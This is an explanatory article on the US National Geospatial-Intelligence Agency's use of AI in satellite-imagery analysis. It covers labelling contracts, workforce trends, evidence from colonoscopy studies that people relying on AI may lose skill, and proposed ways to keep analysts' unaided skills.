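When the software holds back a count because most of a base's bombers seem to be gone, the analyst checks for cloud, opens yesterday's image and looks for a radar image from the same morning. She may find that the bombers have moved into new shelters, which matters more than the count.

Setting the threshold for reporting a detection takes knowledge of the images as well as statistics. Developers can show an analyst 50 detections that score just below the current threshold. If she recognises 30 of them as real launchers, lowering the threshold to include all 50 would add about three true reports for every two false ones. She can also identify the bases where the extra true reports would justify the false ones, because she knows where a missed launcher matters most.

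Many people can learn to draw a box around a launcher parked in the open, so an experienced analyst is more useful for deciding hard cases, such as whether to label a shape under netting, and for settling disagreements between labellers. Kalweit said in 2018 that NGA had its most consistent success when developers worked alongside its analysts and image scientists, which is a reason not to leave labelling entirely to a contractor.

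Judging intent is the work that analysts most want to keep. Kalweit expected friction if a machine began to tell analysts what an activity meant. They wanted it to suggest hypotheses they could test with colleagues. In May 2026, Breaking Defense quoted Bredenkamp as saying that asking "What does this actually mean?" was irreplaceable human expertise. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026), Jay Harless, NGA's director of human development, said the agency would never use AI for final assessments and decision-making.

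The boundary may be less firm than Harless suggested. In June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate operations director, said he was moving from using AI to understand history to using it to help predict the future. Baker still makes the judgement, but helping to predict is close to the work Kalweit's analysts wanted to protect. Harless also didn't define a final assessment, and a machine-made aircraft count may not qualify as one.

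### Hiring, training and the labelling contract

Whitworth told the AI+ Expo in June 2025 that humans would be important as "coaches and mentors" to the models. Breaking Defense reported that he meant people with more than 40 years' service, whose intuition he thought made them best suited to keep refining the software.

Contractors will do much of the labelling, though. On 25 September 2025, NGA awarded a labelling contract called Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020. NGA's *Contract Announcements* gives the contract's ceiling as $708.3 million. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* says the work will run for up to seven years, with partners including BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor. If NGA spent the full amount over seven years, it would average about $101 million a year. In July 2024, NGA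 gave Scale AI a one-year, $24 million contract to label data for NGA Maven. The difference between these figures doesn't show how much Maven's labelling has grown, because Sequoia also serves other NGA programmes and other agencies, and actual spending may stay well below the ceiling.

NGA has not disclosed how it divides the labelling between contractors and its own analysts. If contractors label everything, including the hard cases, the agency will pay for corrections to its models without its junior analysts learning from them.

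The agency has also changed its staff requirements. In Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026), a Defense One story, Baker says that every new hire must prove some capability in AI and data management, and that all employees must take training in both. Harless's deputy, Sasha Muth, said in April that the agency would spend much of the year working out when and how analysts should use AI and reassessing the qualifications for entry-level jobs, according to CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top*. Neither mentioned practice in reading images without AI. Hiring for data skills and training people to use models could leave the agency with analysts who use the software well but can't tell when it is wrong.

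### Has AI replaced analysts?

Muth acknowledged that many employees fear losing their jobs. In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth said that 20 people at Fort Bragg, using NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System, had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, which may not have reassured those employees. Two weeks later, he said that the agency was not fearful about whether AI replaces people's jobs.

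NGA's workforce seems to have shrunk. Whitworth put it at about 16,000 in late 2024, and NGA's deputy director put it at over 15,000 in 2026. In June 2026, the agency's website listed about 14,500, including military staff and contractors. The last figure is about 9 percent lower than the first, but officials round their numbers and may count contractors differently.

Public evidence links departures from NGA to government-wide cuts, not to AI. Defense One's *Largest US intelligence agencies press employees to resign* (February 2025) reported that NGA had offered its staff deferred resignation, which let employees leave early and still receive several more months' pay. NGA and other large intelligence agencies made the offer on instructions from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Nobody has published how many people left NGA, or how many of them were imagery analysts. AI may have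 made it easier for managers to leave jobs unfilled, but that is speculation. By mid-2026 the agency was hiring again.

Which employees left may matter more than how many did. An offer to resign with pay can especially appeal to people near retirement, including the veterans Whitworth wanted as coaches. NGA could lose much of its ability to correct models in unusual conditions even if fairly few of these veterans leave.

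### How junior analysts learn what normal looks like

A new analyst who confirms detections at the same airfield every day learns, without separate instruction, where the crews park their trucks, how the hangars' shadows move in winter and what the base looks like before its autumn exercise. After a few thousand images, she notices when something is out of place. She needs that sense of what is normal to investigate anomalies or judge intent.

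In April 2026, Muth said her biggest fear was that in five years the agency would lose a lot of expertise because it had automated the tasks that helped people understand their tradecraft. She was talking about human-resources staff, but the same could happen to imagery analysts.

The loss of expertise would take years to show. Suppose it takes ten years to become expert enough to correct a model, and the agency stopped giving recruits routine imagery work in 2025. People hired before then would keep becoming experts until 2035, so managers would see no shortage for a decade. If the agency restored the old training in 2035, the first new experts would be ready in 2045.

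This argument holds only if confirming items teaches analysts to interpret imagery. An analyst who clicks "accept" every few seconds may learn little, and she seldom finds out whether she was right. A course built from archived images with known answers could show a recruit more decoys in a week than she would see in years of routine work, and correct her mistakes immediately. Such a course would be a good replacement for part of the apprenticeship, but it would be less effective at teaching the routines at one base, which analysts learn by following it for months.

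### Doctors working without AI

No published study seems to have measured the unaided skill of imagery analysts, or of intelligence analysts more generally, before and after they began to use AI. A former US deputy assistant secretary of defense warned in Just Security that regular use of generative AI may erode national-security staff's ability to think critically, but did not measure this effect. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search live video of the bowel for adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer.

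*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

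These doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the fall, even people with long experience can start to perform somewhat worse within months.

Critics doubt that it did, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out their published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and few doctors took part. Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths declined significantly.

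The differences in age and sex don't explain the result. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower, compared with 27 percent before adjustment. Other differences could still matter, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

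The objection about the other measures is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas detected per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced growths stayed at about 0.06 per examination, which suggests that any decline in detection mainly affected less serious growths. However, they were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change. The study's main weakness is that it compared two periods without a control group, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

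A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
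|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. Afterwards, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group differed significantly from where it started. The researchers planned this trial in advance, which is an advantage over the Polish study, which used past examinations. But neither study had a separate control group, and the trial's results are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

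In a study of only six people, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones. The medical evidence as a whole still makes skill loss a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show that the loss is common or how long it lasts.

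### From the clinic to the imagery desk

Doctors using AI still examine every patient, while NGA's analysts would stop looking at some images, so the analysts' performance could decline more than the doctors' did. But a colonoscopy also depends on how carefully the doctor moves the instrument and how long she looks in real time, whereas an analyst can enlarge a still image and come back to it later. Budzyń and colleagues measured what doctors found, so they couldn't separate lost skill from lost attention. If the Polish doctors had only become less attentive, the result would be weak evidence that analysts would forget what a launcher looks like.

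Experiments with other tasks suggest that the effects of AI help depend on how people use it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, and people who did more of the reasoning themselves gained more ability. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 12 fraction problems later solved fewer problems alone and gave up on more.

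*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted AI did better in practice and worse afterwards than students who had none, but a tutor designed to support their own reasoning largely avoided the harm. These were short experiments with beginners, so they apply better to NGA's recruits than to its veterans. They are a reason to have recruits commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Baker hopes his AI agent will one day help train him, and an agent that required his answer first might do so without weakening his skill.

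### Ways to preserve the skill

Blind reading, in which analysts read images without seeing the machine's output, is the remedy that adds the least work, because a good audit already requires it. It takes one hour of the eight-hour shift in the illustrative day. Analysts learn from it only if they find out the right answer, so somebody must obtain a later photograph or another source for at least some of the images. That will often take more work than the reading.

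Recruits need the practice most, but they make poor auditors because they miss more errors. NGA could have a recruit and a veteran read the same image separately, use the veteran's answer for the audit, and then have them discuss any differences. This would double the reading time. At 20 images a day, a recruit would read about 4,400 in a 220-day working year.

Analysts could also set aside regular days to make a product from start to finish without the software. One day a month would take about 5 percent of their working time. If they have time for only 30 of 90 airfields, they could count aircraft at those 30 by hand while the software covers the other 60. The manual counts would reach readers later, so the agency should choose airfields where a few hours' delay does little harm. These days would also test whether NGA could continue making a product after switching off a faulty model.

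The Polish study is a reason not to rely on such days alone. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the study, or 47 percent, without it. If the fall was real, doing nearly half the work unaided did not prevent it. Experts quoted by The Decoder responded to the study by recommending regular practice without AI, which the doctors were already getting. Practice may need feedback and deliberate effort to work, and nobody has tested how much an imagery analyst needs.

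Rotation would move analysts between supervising software and work that still requires a person. Recruits could spend their first two years on products that NGA continues to review, such as target nominations and warnings. A beginner's mistake could do the most harm in those products, so a senior analyst would have to check the recruit's work, which might delay it. Veterans could return to manual work for one month in every six, but they might miss the start of a change in their usual region while they were away from it.

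These remedies are worth funding indefinitely only if NGA measures whether they work. Managers can't tell from the team's ordinary output, because the software may be producing most of it. Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's AI-assisted results overestimated how well those people would do alone. NGA would have to test analysts without the software, using a set of images with known answers, including some with snow, haze or decoys.

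A test of 100 images is too short to show a small decline in one person. If an analyst normally gets 80 percent right, her score could change by about 11 percentage points between two tests by chance. If the errors of 50 analysts are independent, their average would be accurate to within about two points, which is enough to detect a fall as large as the one in Poland. The agency should give the first test before a team stops confirming each item, so that it has a baseline for later scores.

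Analysts don't need to keep every skill. If software counts parked bombers in clear weather better than people do, NGA can let analysts get slower at this, as long as they can still recognise a wrong count. It should have them practise instead on images the software handles poorly and on bases where someone may have to judge what a change means.
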